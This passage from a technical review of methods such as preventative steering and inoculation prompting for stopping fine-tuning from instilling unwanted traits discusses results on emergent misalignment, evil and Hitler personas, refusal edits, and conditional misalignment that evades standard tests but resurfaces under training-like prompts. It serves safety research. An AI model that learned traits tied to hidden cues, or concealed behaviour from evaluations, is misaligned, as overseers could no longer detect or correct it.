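An intervention that only blocks updates can't do this. When a model trains on its own answers, its starting weights already fit the data about as well as any weights could, so the gradient averages out to roughly zero and there is no update towards the trait to prevent. Adding $\varepsilon v$ makes the model fit its own answers worse, and training then changes the weights to compensate. In the simplest case, the earlier layers learn to write $-\varepsilon v$ at the point where the vector enters. During training the two cancel, and after training only the learned part remains:

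$$\underbrace{h - \varepsilon v + \varepsilon v = h}_{\text{during training}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{h - \varepsilon v}_{\text{after the vector is removed}}$$

The finished model is then permanently steered away from the trait. Training need not reach this exact solution, but anything that offsets the vector will have a similar effect once the vector is removed. Self-generated data is therefore a good place to look for the counteracting component in the weights. With that data, the undefended weight diff should be little more than noise, so nearly everything systematic in the steered diff would be compensation.

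Results for traits that a model already has also support this view, since blocking an update would leave those traits unchanged. When Grant and colleagues retrained their heavily evil model on the same evil data, steering lowered its score by 8.9 points at strength 0.5, 61.0 at strength 2 and 88.4 at strength 9, compared with retraining without steering. The score for pirate speech fell from 87.9 to 12.9 in a model that had learned it, and the score for capitals fell from 97.8 to 25.1. A model trained to be optimistic ended at 72.1, below the original model's 77.7. Hallucination was again the exception.

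Inoculation prompts did very little in the same situation. No set of one to ten prompts lowered the heavily evil model's score by more than 1.6 points, and pirate speech fell only to 80.2. Single fixed prompts did better on models that had acquired less evil. Compared with undefended retraining, they lowered the score by 4.8 points on average after a full first round of training, and by 8.7 and 10.4 points in two cases where the first round was shorter. The runs also used different random seeds, so the length of the first round may not fully explain the difference. But the pattern is what one would expect if a prompt can only account for the part of the data that the model does not yet predict well.

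### Explaining away

Bhalla and colleagues give this idea a mathematical form. They start from training that maximises a reward $r(x,y)$ for giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. A known result gives the best possible outcome:

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The formula multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, which researchers call tilting the distribution. Suppose the reward is a sum of separate parts, $r = \sum_i \log c_i$, where $c_i(x,y)$ measures how clearly the answer expresses concept $i$. The tilt then splits into one factor per concept, equal to $c_i$ raised to the power $1/\beta$. One of these factors may belong to a concept that nobody meant to reward, such as flattery. Steering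 towards that concept gives a modified starting model $\pi_0^{v}$, which already assigns more probability to flattering answers. Training then has only the remaining gap to close. If what it learns carries over unchanged once the vector is gone, then in the simplest case the deployed model is

$$\pi_{\text{deployed}} \;\propto\; \pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)\cdot\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_0^{v}}$$

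This is the outcome of ordinary training divided by the factor the vector supplied. If the vector supplied exactly the factor for flattery, the division cancels that factor and leaves the factors for other concepts unchanged. An inoculation prompt works the same way, with the prompted model in place of $\pi_0^{v}$.

For fine-tuning on fixed text, ordinary training produces roughly the distribution of the text itself. The formula then accounts for several of the results above. With self-generated data, ordinary training reproduces $\pi_0$, and dividing by the vector's factor leaves less of the trait than the model started with. The same happens with a model that already has the trait, because it already fits the trait data. If a prompt is used on such a model instead of a vector, the division does almost nothing, since telling an evil model to be evil hardly changes its answers. The formula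 therefore covers both blocking and counteracting, and which one occurs depends on whether the vector supplies more of the trait than the model still has to learn from the data.

The account depends on assumptions that often fail, including that the concepts are statistically independent. Bhalla and colleagues tested this assumption by training Llama-3.1-8B on an open dataset of preferred and rejected answers, which made the model overuse bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. They intervened on one kind of formatting at a time and counted all five. Every type of intervention they tried, including steering and inoculation prompts, also reduced formatting it did not target, because the dataset tends to reward the different kinds together. Interventions based on narrower features had smaller side effects but also removed less of the targeted formatting. Explaining away therefore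 predicts some collateral suppression when wanted and unwanted behaviour occur together in the data.

Another assumption, which may not hold, is that removing the vector leaves everything else unchanged. In a separate experiment, Bhalla and colleagues applied a refusal vector while training on the preferred answers, hoping to strengthen refusals of harmful requests. Afterwards, the same vector had less influence on how often the model refused. Recomputing the vector from the trained model reduced this loss of influence but did not eliminate it. They attribute the loss to training bypassing the intervention. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers, which is closer to explaining away, kept the vector more effective. If training can change how strongly a model responds to a direction, measuring along the old direction may miss some of what the intervention did.

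One result from Grant and colleagues also fits the explaining-away account poorly. The pirate vector for Qwen3-4B protected the model well at strength 3, but adding it to the untrained model at that strength produced no pirate speech (a score of 0.1 out of 100). If the vector explains away pirate speech, it should make that speech more likely. The increase may have been too small to show up in sampled answers, so the result counts against the account without refuting it.

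### The loss on the trait data

The explaining-away hypothesis can also be tested before training. If the vector or prompt accounts for the evil in the data, adding it should lower the model's loss on the evil answers. Grant and colleagues measured the average loss per token on these answers, in nats. A loss of $L$ nats corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-L}$ for the correct next token.

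| Added to the untrained model | Loss (nats) | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.703 | 2.5% |
| Evil prompts | 3.358 | 3.5% |
| Neutral prompts | 3.831 | 2.2% |
| Evil vector, strength 2 | 3.968 | 1.9% |
| Random vector, same length | 3.938 | 1.9% |

The evil prompts pass this test, but the evil vector fails it because, at the strength used in the main experiments, it makes the evil answers harder to predict, by about as much as a random vector does. Weaker steering lowers the loss, most of all at strength 0.75, but the benefit is gone soon after strength 1. The defence keeps improving well beyond that point, with the final evil score falling from 63.3 at strength 1 to 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. Explaining away in the ordinary sense can therefore account for at most the first part of the protection.

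It would be tempting to treat the higher loss as separate evidence that strong steering disrupts training. But the slope of the loss in $\varepsilon$ equals the activation gradient along $v$, summed over tokens, which is the relation that explained the random-vector result. It is exact, by the chain rule, because the vector can affect the loss only through the steered activations. Let $S(\varepsilon)$ be that sum with its sign reversed, so that it is positive when the signal is amplifying. Integrating from zero gives the loss at any strength:

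$$\mathcal L(\varepsilon) = \mathcal L(0) - \int_0^{\varepsilon} S(u)\,du$$

As the vector's strength increases, the loss falls while the signal is amplifying, reaches its minimum where the signal changes sign, and then rises while the signal is attenuating. For the evil vector, the loss returns to its original value a little above strength 1. At strength 2, the loss is raised and the gradient reversed, both because there is more of the vector than fits the data, and training works against the excess.

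Grant and colleagues checked the relationship on 44 curves across two vectors, two datasets and several kinds of prompt. The summed signal changed sign at the minimum of the loss, as it must. A more informative result was that the best steering strength dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 when evil prompts were already present. The prompts had supplied most of what the vector could usefully add, which is good evidence that the two overlap in what they explain.

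The overlap is incomplete, though. The prompts lower the loss more than steering does at any strength, yet they move the gradient less along the evil axis, so most of their benefit must come from other directions. Grant and colleagues suggest that the loss summarises how large the model's errors are, while the gradient cosine describes which way they point along one chosen axis. If so, the gradient view and the explaining-away account describe the same training signal, and these measurements can't be used to choose between them. The loss figures are also averages over whole answers, in which many words have nothing to do with evil. A vector could make the evil words easier to predict and everything else harder without this showing in the average.

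### Pairing a wanted trait with an unwanted one

A learning rate of zero also prevents every trait, so a fair test has to show what the model did learn. Riché and colleagues built nine such tests, using models from five families. In one, the training data were reckless extreme-sports recommendations translated into French. Training on narrow bad advice like this can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. In other tests, the wanted and unwanted traits were capital letters and hate speech, or academic references and misalignment caused by bad medical advice.

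The wanted trait is also one that should generalise beyond the training questions. If the only aim were to learn narrow advice without broad misalignment, a method that suppressed all generalisation would look excellent, and few developers would want it. To compare results across experiments, the researchers rescaled both traits. Let $D$ be how much of the wanted trait a model shows and $U$ how much of the unwanted one:

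$$\tilde D = \frac{D - D_{\text{start}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{start}}}, \qquad \tilde U = \frac{U - U_{\text{start}}}{U_{\text{undefended}} - U_{\text{start}}}$$

The clean model trains on data with only the wanted trait. Both values are clipped to between 0 and 1. When choosing between versions of a method, the researchers used the difference $\tilde D - \tilde U$, which is positive only if the model learns more of the wanted trait than the unwanted one. A method therefore gets no credit for slowing all learning equally, since a model that learns nothing scores 0, as does a model that learns half of each trait.

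The researchers compared preventative steering and CAFT with KL regularisation, which deliberately restrains training by penalising changes to the model's predictions on neutral text. The loss becomes $\mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$, where the KL term measures how far the new predictions have moved from the old ones. KL regularisation performed worst overall, even though the researchers picked the best of three values of $\lambda$ for each experiment. CAFT also did worse on average than preventative steering and inoculation prompting. Neither preventative steering nor inoculation prompting was better than the other on both traits at once, and both offered a poorer trade-off than the inoculation adapters.

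Preventative steering gave better results on average than KL regularisation. This counts against the view that it works mainly by slowing the model's learning in general, since the two methods should then have had similar results. The evidence is fairly weak, because the ranking varied a lot between experiments and the confidence intervals on the averages are wide. The CAFT result also comes from a modified version of the method, with directions taken from the inoculation adapter, so it may understate how well the original works.

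Defenders of the gradient view can answer the collateral evidence by arguing that a partly selective intervention still counts as selective. Their best case comes from Grant and colleagues, who trained a model on Spanish answers in capital letters while steering with a capitals vector at strength 1. The model learned almost none of the capitals, scoring 0.3, but scored 95.1 for Spanish. Inoculation prompts against capitals blocked both habits, regardless of the number of prompts. Steering against evil was also much more selective on other models than on Qwen2.5-7B. It more than halved the evil score on Qwen3-4B while leaving capitals at 98%, and nearly halved it on Llama-3.1-8B while leaving capitals at 97%.

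The reply is evidence against the claim that steering merely slows learning. It doesn't show that steering only removes a mechanism, because a selective intervention can still add a counteracting update, as the benign data show. There is also no good way yet to predict how much steering will harm other learning. A rise in the loss on evil answers doesn't seem to be a reliable warning sign. On Qwen2.5-7B, the model began to lose capitals at about the strength where the vector started to raise that loss, but on Llama-3.1-8B, the vector raised it by 3.7 nats at the strength used and the model still learned the capitals almost perfectly.

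## The view that the behaviour is learned by another route or under a condition

Grant and colleagues deleted the gradient's component along the evil vector throughout an undefended run, and the model still became thoroughly evil because the data had taught the trait through other directions. A model usually has more than one way to produce a behaviour, so a researcher who monitors a single direction may see no change there while the behaviour develops through others. The model may also learn the trait but make it depend on something in the training context, in which case ordinary tests, which lack that context, don't detect it. In both cases, the target direction can look normal even though the model has the trait.

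### A behaviour that returned while the edit stayed in place

In the best-documented case, Glass and colleagues edited the weights of five models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, along one direction and then fine-tuned them. One edit suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and another shortened the models' answers. They used either supervised fine-tuning on general instructions and answers, or RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which the model writes its own answers and a second model scores them. They let training change all the weights to create the hardest test of whether the edit would survive.

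The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

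The researchers estimate that only about 0.1% of the supervised examples (some 260 of 262,144) contained a refusal, yet that was enough to undo 69% of the edit's effect on average. RLHF undid almost none of it, but the two kinds of training also used different data and learning rates, so the comparison doesn't show that RLHF itself preserves the edit better. The brevity edit cut the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7, and supervised fine-tuning raised it only to 68.6, though the effect varied by model. The three Llama models' answers stayed at least as short as the edit had made them, while Qwen3-14B's returned most of the way to their original length and SOLAR's returned fully.

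To find out whether training had reversed the edit, Glass and colleagues compared three versions of each edited matrix: the original, the edited and the fine-tuned. If $d$ is the edited direction, with length 1, the row of numbers $d^\top W$ gives how strongly each input to the matrix $W$ makes it write along $d$. The vector recovery ratio measures how much of that row's original length training restored:

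$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{ft}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edit}}\rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{orig}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edit}}\rVert}$$

A value of 0 means that training restored none of it, and 1 means all of it. But training could restore the length with different contents, so the researchers also compared the fine-tuning update $U = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{edit}}$ with the edit $E = W_{\text{edit}} - W_{\text{orig}}$ directly. The reversal fraction is

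$$\text{rev} = -\frac{\langle U, E\rangle_F}{\lVert E\rVert_F^2}$$

where $\langle U, E\rangle_F$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. It equals 1 if the update exactly cancels the edit.

Across the 20 runs, $\rho$ averaged 0.004 and never reached 0.02. Training reversed 0.09% of an edit on average, and at most 0.79%. Even in the runs where refusals came back, $\rho$ averaged 0.010.

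Training did change the weights along $d$, though, on average by 2.9 times as much as along a random direction. In the six runs where the edit had removed the direction completely, the researchers also compared the update's component along $d$ with the original row $d^\top W_{\text{orig}}$. The cosine was 0.071, so only about half of one per cent of the component's squared length went towards restoring the old pattern. Someone who inspected only these weights would have concluded that refusals were still suppressed, even though the models were again refusing most harmful requests.

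### What the weight measurements leave open

Glass and colleagues conclude that the behaviour must have returned through other pathways. Their results are compatible with this but don't establish it. Weight recovery and behavioural recovery did not correlate significantly across the runs ($r = 0.23$, $n = 20$), which gives the conclusion some support. But with so few runs, the 95% interval for the correlation extends from about −0.24 to 0.61, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The run with the largest reversal fraction was also the run in which refusals returned most completely, which weakly suggests such a relationship.

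The low cosine is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose a matrix receives the input $z_t$ at token $t$ and writes to the residual stream, where the activation gradient is $g_t$. One step of plain gradient descent changes the matrix's row along $d$ by

$$d^\top U = -\eta \sum_t (d\cdot g_t)\, z_t^\top$$

The new row is a weighted sum of inputs from the fine-tuning data, and it is large when those data push activations along $d$. There is no particular reason to expect it to resemble the original row, which came from the model's entire earlier training. Fine-tuning could therefore teach the model to write along $d$ again in response to harmful requests, and the cosine with the original row would still be close to zero. A low $\rho$ doesn't rule this out either, because a short row that matches the relevant inputs closely can write as much along $d$ as a longer row that matches them loosely.

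The measurements show that training did not restore the old weights, but not whether refusal still depends on the old direction. A researcher could test this by suppressing the direction again in the fine-tuned model and checking whether the refusals disappear. Glass and colleagues expect that the refusals would remain, but they did not run this test or trace the alternative pathways. They also measured only the output matrices of the attention modules and MLPs, so the recovery could have come from changes in the parts of attention that select which information to pass on.

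In practice, it hardly matters which explanation is right. Measurements along the old direction miss the refusals if the refusals use a new direction, and comparison with the old weights misses them if they use the old direction through new weights.

### From an edited model to a defended one

An important limit of the analogy with training-time interventions is that the edit stayed in the model, so later training had to work around it. Preventative steering and CAFT are applied only during training, so any workaround would have to form during that run.

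CAFT puts pressure on the model to learn the behaviour by another route. The training data still contain the unwanted answers, and the model can learn them through directions outside the removed subspace or in layers after the last projection. Preventative steering creates less of this pressure because it leaves every direction available.

Another difference is that refusal was an existing behaviour. Unedited models still refused at an average rate of 0.94 after the same supervised fine-tuning, so the edited models may only have had to reconnect an ability they already had. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not adopt the evil persona by default, but it was already able to, since it wrote the evil training data itself. Fine-tuning had to teach only the tendency to do this unprompted, which makes the two cases more alike than they first appear.

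No one has directly shown a steered model learning the behaviour by another route. The nearest thing to evidence is that the steered model still showed some evil behaviour although its activations had moved away from the evil end of the axis.

### Traits that appear only in some contexts

The evidence for conditional traits is much more extensive, but it comes from behaviour, not weights. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three ways of reducing emergent misalignment: diluting the harmful data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They did not test preventative steering. With each of the three methods, models gave few or no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but more when the prompt resembled the training data.

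Dilution adds no cue to the training text, but models can still learn to misbehave only under a certain condition. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But a system prompt that borrowed the format of the coding examples raised the rate to 22.3% in models trained with only 20% insecure code. The models had learned the condition from the data. An intervention on activations also leaves the training text unchanged, so a model can still learn to use features of this kind as a condition.

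With inoculation prompting, the cue is the prompt. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt with instructions to answer trivia wrongly and help honestly with everything else. When they put the prompt back, 21.6% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, even though the instructions were to be honest there. Prompts with similar wording, or even the opposite meaning, also brought back some of the misalignment.

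Those wrong answers came from a different model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had written itself under the same prompt. A model learns almost nothing from its own unaltered output, so they discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a" to give training something to change. Now 11.6% of answers were misaligned under the original prompt, and none were under the similar and opposite prompts. In further tests on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, conditional misalignment was greater when the training data was less probable under the model, as the explaining-away account would predict. However, training on a model's own answers isn't a dependable remedy, since it helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially and Qwen3-32B hardly at all.

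The condition can also make a trait stronger than it would be without any defence. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with many harmless ones. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers when asked their name in the format of those training examples. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. When the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, the rate was close to 100%. Under a prompt that only resembled it, some models stayed at 0% and others reached 90%, though they differed only in the random seed for training. When the researchers inoculated with a differently worded prompt, the persona returned only under prompts very close to the one used in training.

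Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this process conditionalization. They report that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can prevent a learned trait from carrying over to contexts without the prompt, and that this can weaken the wanted trait as well. Rephrasing the prompt from example to example reduces the effect, which brings back the wanted trait but also more of the unwanted one. If part of a fixed prompt's success comes from the mismatch between training and testing, a varied set of prompts should protect less well, as it did in the evil experiments.

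### Putting the prompt or the vector back

An obvious test for a conditional trait is to restore the training condition in the finished model. The result needs a baseline, because a prompt that asks for bad behaviour can produce it in a model with no hidden trait. Riché and colleagues found that direct requests could bring out the unwanted trait after inoculation prompting, after training with their adapters and, to a lesser extent, after training on clean data. They suspect that fine-tuning had worn away some of the models' refusals. They therefore propose a corrected measure. If $U_{\text{trained}}(P)$ is how much of the trait the trained model shows under a prompt $P$, and $N$ is a neutral prompt, the strength of the condition is

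$$B(P) = \big[U_{\text{trained}}(P) - U_{\text{trained}}(N)\big] - \big[U_{\text{start}}(P) - U_{\text{start}}(N)\big]$$

The second bracket subtracts whatever effect the prompt already had on the starting model.

The same correction is needed when a researcher adds the steering vector back to a model trained with preventative steering. Training minimised the loss on trait-filled data with the vector in place, so the model should produce such text when the vector is restored, whether the trait comes from the vector or from the weights. If the vector supplies the trait, adding it to the starting model would have much the same effect. Only a stronger response in the trained model than in the starting one would be evidence that the weights had learned to produce the trait whenever activations move in the vector's direction.

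There is some reason to expect the second result at the strength used in the main evil experiments, because the vector alone made the evil answers less probable. The weights must therefore be at least partly responsible for making those answers probable by the end of training, though much of their contribution may be ordinary learning of style and vocabulary.

A vector seems safer to remove than a prompt because a user who can only type text can't add it back. Riché and colleagues make this argument for inoculation adapters. In three setups, they tested system prompts that never asked for the unwanted trait but negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. Models trained with inoculation prompting leaked the trait under such prompts, while models trained with the basic adapter showed no new leakage. A second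 AI system also searched for prompts that made the adapter-trained models worse than the starting model, holding 20 ten-turn conversations with each model it audited, and found none. The researchers call this weak evidence because another search might succeed.

The argument is less complete for a persona vector. Researchers derive the vector from prompts that ask for the trait, so such a prompt puts part of it back. One would expect a steered model to be most vulnerable to plain requests for the trait and less vulnerable to prompts that only resemble something from training.

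Direct comparisons of the two methods are few and small. In most of them, steered models showed less of the trait than inoculated models when both were tested with the inoculation prompt, although in one setting the two were about equal. This test is biased towards steering, because only the inoculated models had trained with that prompt. Tests with the steering vector put back are fairer, but misalignment rates in them were too low to rank the methods firmly.

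### Dependence on the system prompt

The evil experiments provide the clearest sign that steering itself can leave a conditional trait. Grant and colleagues trained their models with a short, generic system prompt and normally tested them with the same one. When they tested with Qwen's default system prompt instead, the steered model's evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, and the inoculated model's from 31.6 to 1.2. The undefended model's score, which was above 90, fell by only 6.7 points.

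In both defended models, most of the remaining evil behaviour depended on the system prompt used in training, which has nothing to do with evil, whereas the undefended model showed the trait largely regardless of the prompt. A developer who tested the steered model only under the default prompt would have judged the defence nearly complete and missed the evil behaviour that appeared under the training prompt.

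The result also suggests that a steered model can have a textual trigger, even though neither system prompt requests the trait or resembles the vector. The model probably used the training prompt because it was present in every example. It is uncertain how general this is, since the result concerns one small model and one change of prompt. At stronger settings (steering at strength 9, or a single inoculation prompt), the defended models' trait scores were already close to zero under the training prompt, so changing the prompt could lower them little further.

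### Changing the condition with clean examples

If context determines when a model shows a trait, then changing the contexts in the training data should change when the trait appears. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six setups where most examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait. Its method, stratified inoculation, needs a small set of clean examples, which show only the wanted trait. These receive varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, and all the other examples receive the inoculation prompt. Clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they filled 25% of the training.

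In every setup, the unwanted trait appeared less often than after standard inoculation under every type of prompt that didn't request it, including types absent from training. The models also kept more of the wanted trait. Part of the benefit came from repeating the clean examples. To separate this from the effect of context, Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained further models on the same examples, repeated the same number of times, but put the inoculation prompt on all of them. These models still showed the unwanted trait more often when the prompt didn't request it. Both sets of models had seen identical answers, so the difference must have come from the accompanying prompts.

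Leakage rose substantially when sorting mistakes put answers with the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts, but hardly changed when they put clean answers under the inoculation prompt. This makes sense if the model is learning where the trait belongs, since the first kind of mistake trains it on the trait in contexts where the trait should be absent.

Stratified inoculation narrows the condition under which the trait appears but does not remove the trait, which the model still showed when explicitly asked. Dymkiewicz and colleagues could weaken this response too by replacing some of the unwanted answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The trait then declined roughly in proportion to the share of unwanted answers that remained, and it was still substantial when half had been replaced. They tested a fixed set of prompts and did not search for others that might elicit the trait,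 so the leakage they measured is a lower limit.

### Why conditioning is not the whole explanation

If a defence worked only by giving the model a cue to attach the trait to, any cue present in training and absent in testing should work. Grant and colleagues tried random sentences and neutral instructions as inoculation prompts, and the trained models kept 97% and 95% of the undefended evil score, respectively. Random vectors and rescaled sycophancy vectors had also failed. The researchers then varied the number of prompts, the length of training, the tokens that counted towards the loss and the overall training recipe, but no neutral or random prompt brought the evil score below 92% of its undefended level.

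Prompts for a different bad trait, sycophancy, had less predictable effects. They left 66% of the evil on average, but final scores for individual prompts ranged from 12.1 to 84.0. A cue may not need to name the trait, but it seems to need some content related to the data.

This seems to conflict with Riché and Warncke's finding that arbitrary prompts can suppress traits. The difference may arise because Grant and colleagues kept the same system prompt in training and testing, so removing a neutral sentence changed the context only slightly. But neutral prompts also failed with Tan and colleagues' recipe, in which the inoculation prompt is the whole system prompt and the test uses a different one. The type of data probably matters. Riché and Warncke used seven setups, while the neutral-prompt tests used a single dataset of evil answers in capital letters, except for the main comparison, which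 used the same answers in normal type.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* provides independent evidence that a prompt's content matters. It tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters, two of which had been pretrained in a way meant to improve their alignment. Strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that elicited the trait protected better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection also persisted when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If the models had only learned to be misaligned when given the prompt, restoring it should have brought back all of the misalignment.

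Sycophancy and hallucination declined under preventative steering when the training data showed neither trait. Conditioning also can't explain this decline, because the data contained no such behaviour for the model to learn as conditional on the vector.

These results are evidence against the model tying the trait to an arbitrary cue, but it may still tie the trait to a relevant one. A model could usefully tie a trait to a prompt or vector that makes the trait easier to predict, and Grant and colleagues accept that inoculation prompting may work partly by association. Association would also explain why a single prompt about evil blocked the capital letters, since the model may have made everything distinctive about those answers depend on the prompt.

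## Whether the gradient along a direction decides what the weights learn

The gradient view depends on two claims. The first is that a push on the activations along the evil direction turns into weight updates that move the activations that way, and this has held up fairly well in tests. The second is that those updates are what makes the model evil. This holds only in part, because a strong enough push against the trait keeps the model from learning it, but removing the push towards the trait makes almost no difference.

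### From the activation gradient to the weight update

The weights up to a given layer can affect the loss only through the activations at that layer. Their gradient is therefore a sum over all the tokens, $\sum_{t'} J_{t'}^\top g_{t'}$, where $g_t = \partial\mathcal L/\partial h_t$ is the activation gradient at token $t$ and $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h_t$ with respect to those weights. For a small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, multiplying this sum by $-\eta J_t$ gives the approximate change in $h_t$. Grant and colleagues separate the token's own contribution from that of the others:

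$$\Delta h_t \;\approx\; -\eta\, J_t J_t^\top g_t \;-\; \eta \sum_{t'\neq t} J_t J_{t'}^\top g_{t'}$$

The activation would move exactly along $-g_t$ if there were only one token and $J_tJ_t^\top$ were a multiple of the identity matrix, but neither condition holds in a language model. The weights can move activations easily in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the first term bends the change towards the easy directions. The bend can't exceed 90 degrees, because $g_t^\top J_tJ_t^\top g_t = \lVert J_t^\top g_t\rVert^2$ is never negative.

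The second term has no such limit. For a single matrix $W$ that reads an input $z_t$ and writes $Wz_t$ to the residual stream, the formula reduces to

$$\Delta h_t = -\eta \sum_{t'} (z_t\cdot z_{t'})\, g_{t'}$$

Each token's activation moves along a weighted sum of all the tokens' gradients, and the tokens with the most similar inputs count most. Suppose one token's gradient would move its activation 1 unit towards evil and another's would move its activation 3 units away, and their inputs have length 1 and a dot product of 0.5. The first token's activation then moves by $1 - 0.5\times 3 = -0.5$ units, which is away from evil even though its own gradient points towards it. This is a good reason to average the signal over many tokens rather than rely on any single one.

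Grant and colleagues compared the change in each token's activation with its negative activation gradient, using their one-step updates on evil sequences to all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. The average cosine between the two directions was positive, but they were not interchangeable. At the later layers, the change also pointed towards the evil vector.

In the same test, both steering and inoculation prompts moved the activations less towards the evil vector than the undefended step did, in most or all of the sequences. The activations in those sequences can still have moved slightly towards evil.

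With steering at layer 16, 88% of the sequences turned away, although the vector enters only at layer 20. The activations at layer 16 never contained the vector, so the difference there must come from the gradient that flowed back from later layers. The correction therefore spreads to weights well below layer 20.

Unlike this test, a real run trains LoRA adapters with AdamW, at a tenth of that learning rate, on batches of 32 examples for 439 updates. LoRA probably matters least at the start. The matrix $B$ usually begins at zero and $A$ at random values, so the first plain gradient step changes only $B$. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to the full matrix, that step changes the matrix by $-\eta s^2 G A^\top A$. Multiplying by a random $A$ roughly preserves how similar the inputs are, so the activations move in about the same directions as they would without LoRA. AdamW is a larger departure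 because it rescales each element of the gradient separately.

### When a vector can stand in for a weight update

Preventative steering assumes that a vector added to the activations can do work that the weights would otherwise have to learn. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out when this is true for the type of MLP in most current language models. This MLP multiplies two transformed copies of its input element by element ($\odot$), one of them after a nonlinear function $\phi$, and then applies an output matrix:

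$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_d\, m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h)\odot (W_u h)$$

They compare a small change to the input with a small change to the weights. Writing $a_g = W_gh$ and $a_u = W_uh$, the first-order effects on the output are

$$\Delta_{\text{steer}} \approx W_d\big[\phi'(a_g)\odot a_u\odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + \phi(a_g)\odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\big]$$

$$\Delta_{\text{tune}} \approx W_d\big[\phi'(a_g)\odot a_u\odot (\Delta W_g\,h) + \phi(a_g)\odot (\Delta W_u\,h)\big] + \Delta W_d\, m$$

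The expressions in square brackets have the same form. The last term, which comes from changing the output matrix, has no counterpart, so a vector added before the MLP can't reproduce it, though one added after the MLP can. Adila and colleagues recommend steering at the end of the layer, after the MLP's output is added to the residual stream. Grant and colleagues add the evil vector at the same point.

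The match inside the brackets is incomplete. It requires a single $\Delta h$ that satisfies both $W_g\Delta h = \Delta W_g h$ and $W_u\Delta h = \Delta W_u h$. This $\Delta h$ depends on $h$, so it changes from token to token, whereas preventative steering adds the same vector to every token.

Adila and colleagues trained one constant vector per layer, with the original weights frozen, and compared this with full fine-tuning on six question-answering, mathematics and long-context tasks. Across four models, average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points lower with the constant vectors. When the added shift could depend on the input, the gap was at most 0.9 points. Constant vectors did worst on ListOps, a test of nested operations on lists, where Qwen3-4B scored 11.8 points below full fine-tuning. An evil persona affects nearly every answer in a similar way, so it is probably closer to a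 constant shift than nested list operations are. That would favour steering, but the experiments did not test persona traits.

Even a shift that depends on the input can't always replace a weight update. Adila and colleagues give the example of a layer that adds $F(x) = \max(0,x)$ to its input $x$. Retraining the output matrix can produce $x + cF(x)$ for any $c$, but it never alters negative inputs, because $F$ is zero there. Linear steering after the layer produces $k\,(x + F(x))$, which rescales positive and negative inputs alike. Each method can therefore express functions that the other can't.

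The correspondence also holds only for small changes, and the vector in the main evil experiments is not small. The push towards evil changes sign well below the strength those experiments used. If the loss responded linearly to the vector, adding more of it would keep lowering the loss at the same rate and the push would never change sign. The first-order analysis can therefore explain why a little of the vector substitutes for learning, but not what happens at the strength that gives most of the protection.

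### A linear example

An invented example, which comes from none of the papers, shows what steering leaves for the weights to learn in the simplest possible case. Suppose the data require the activations to shift by $a\,v + b\,u$, where $v$ is the trait direction and $u$ is the direction of everything else in the data, such as the style of the answers. Both have length 1. Steering supplies $\varepsilon v$, and training minimises the squared distance to the required shift. The weights then learn whatever is missing:

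$$w = (a-\varepsilon)\,v + b\,u$$

In this example the negative gradient before training is the same vector, so one projection describes both the initial signal and the final weights:

$$w\cdot v = (a-\varepsilon) + b\,(u\cdot v)$$

The table takes $a = b = 1$ and compares a $u$ that is perpendicular to $v$ with one that overlaps it.

| Steering strength $\varepsilon$ | Trait part learned, $a-\varepsilon$ | Projection on $v$ if $u\cdot v = 0$ | Projection on $v$ if $u\cdot v = 0.5$ |
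|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
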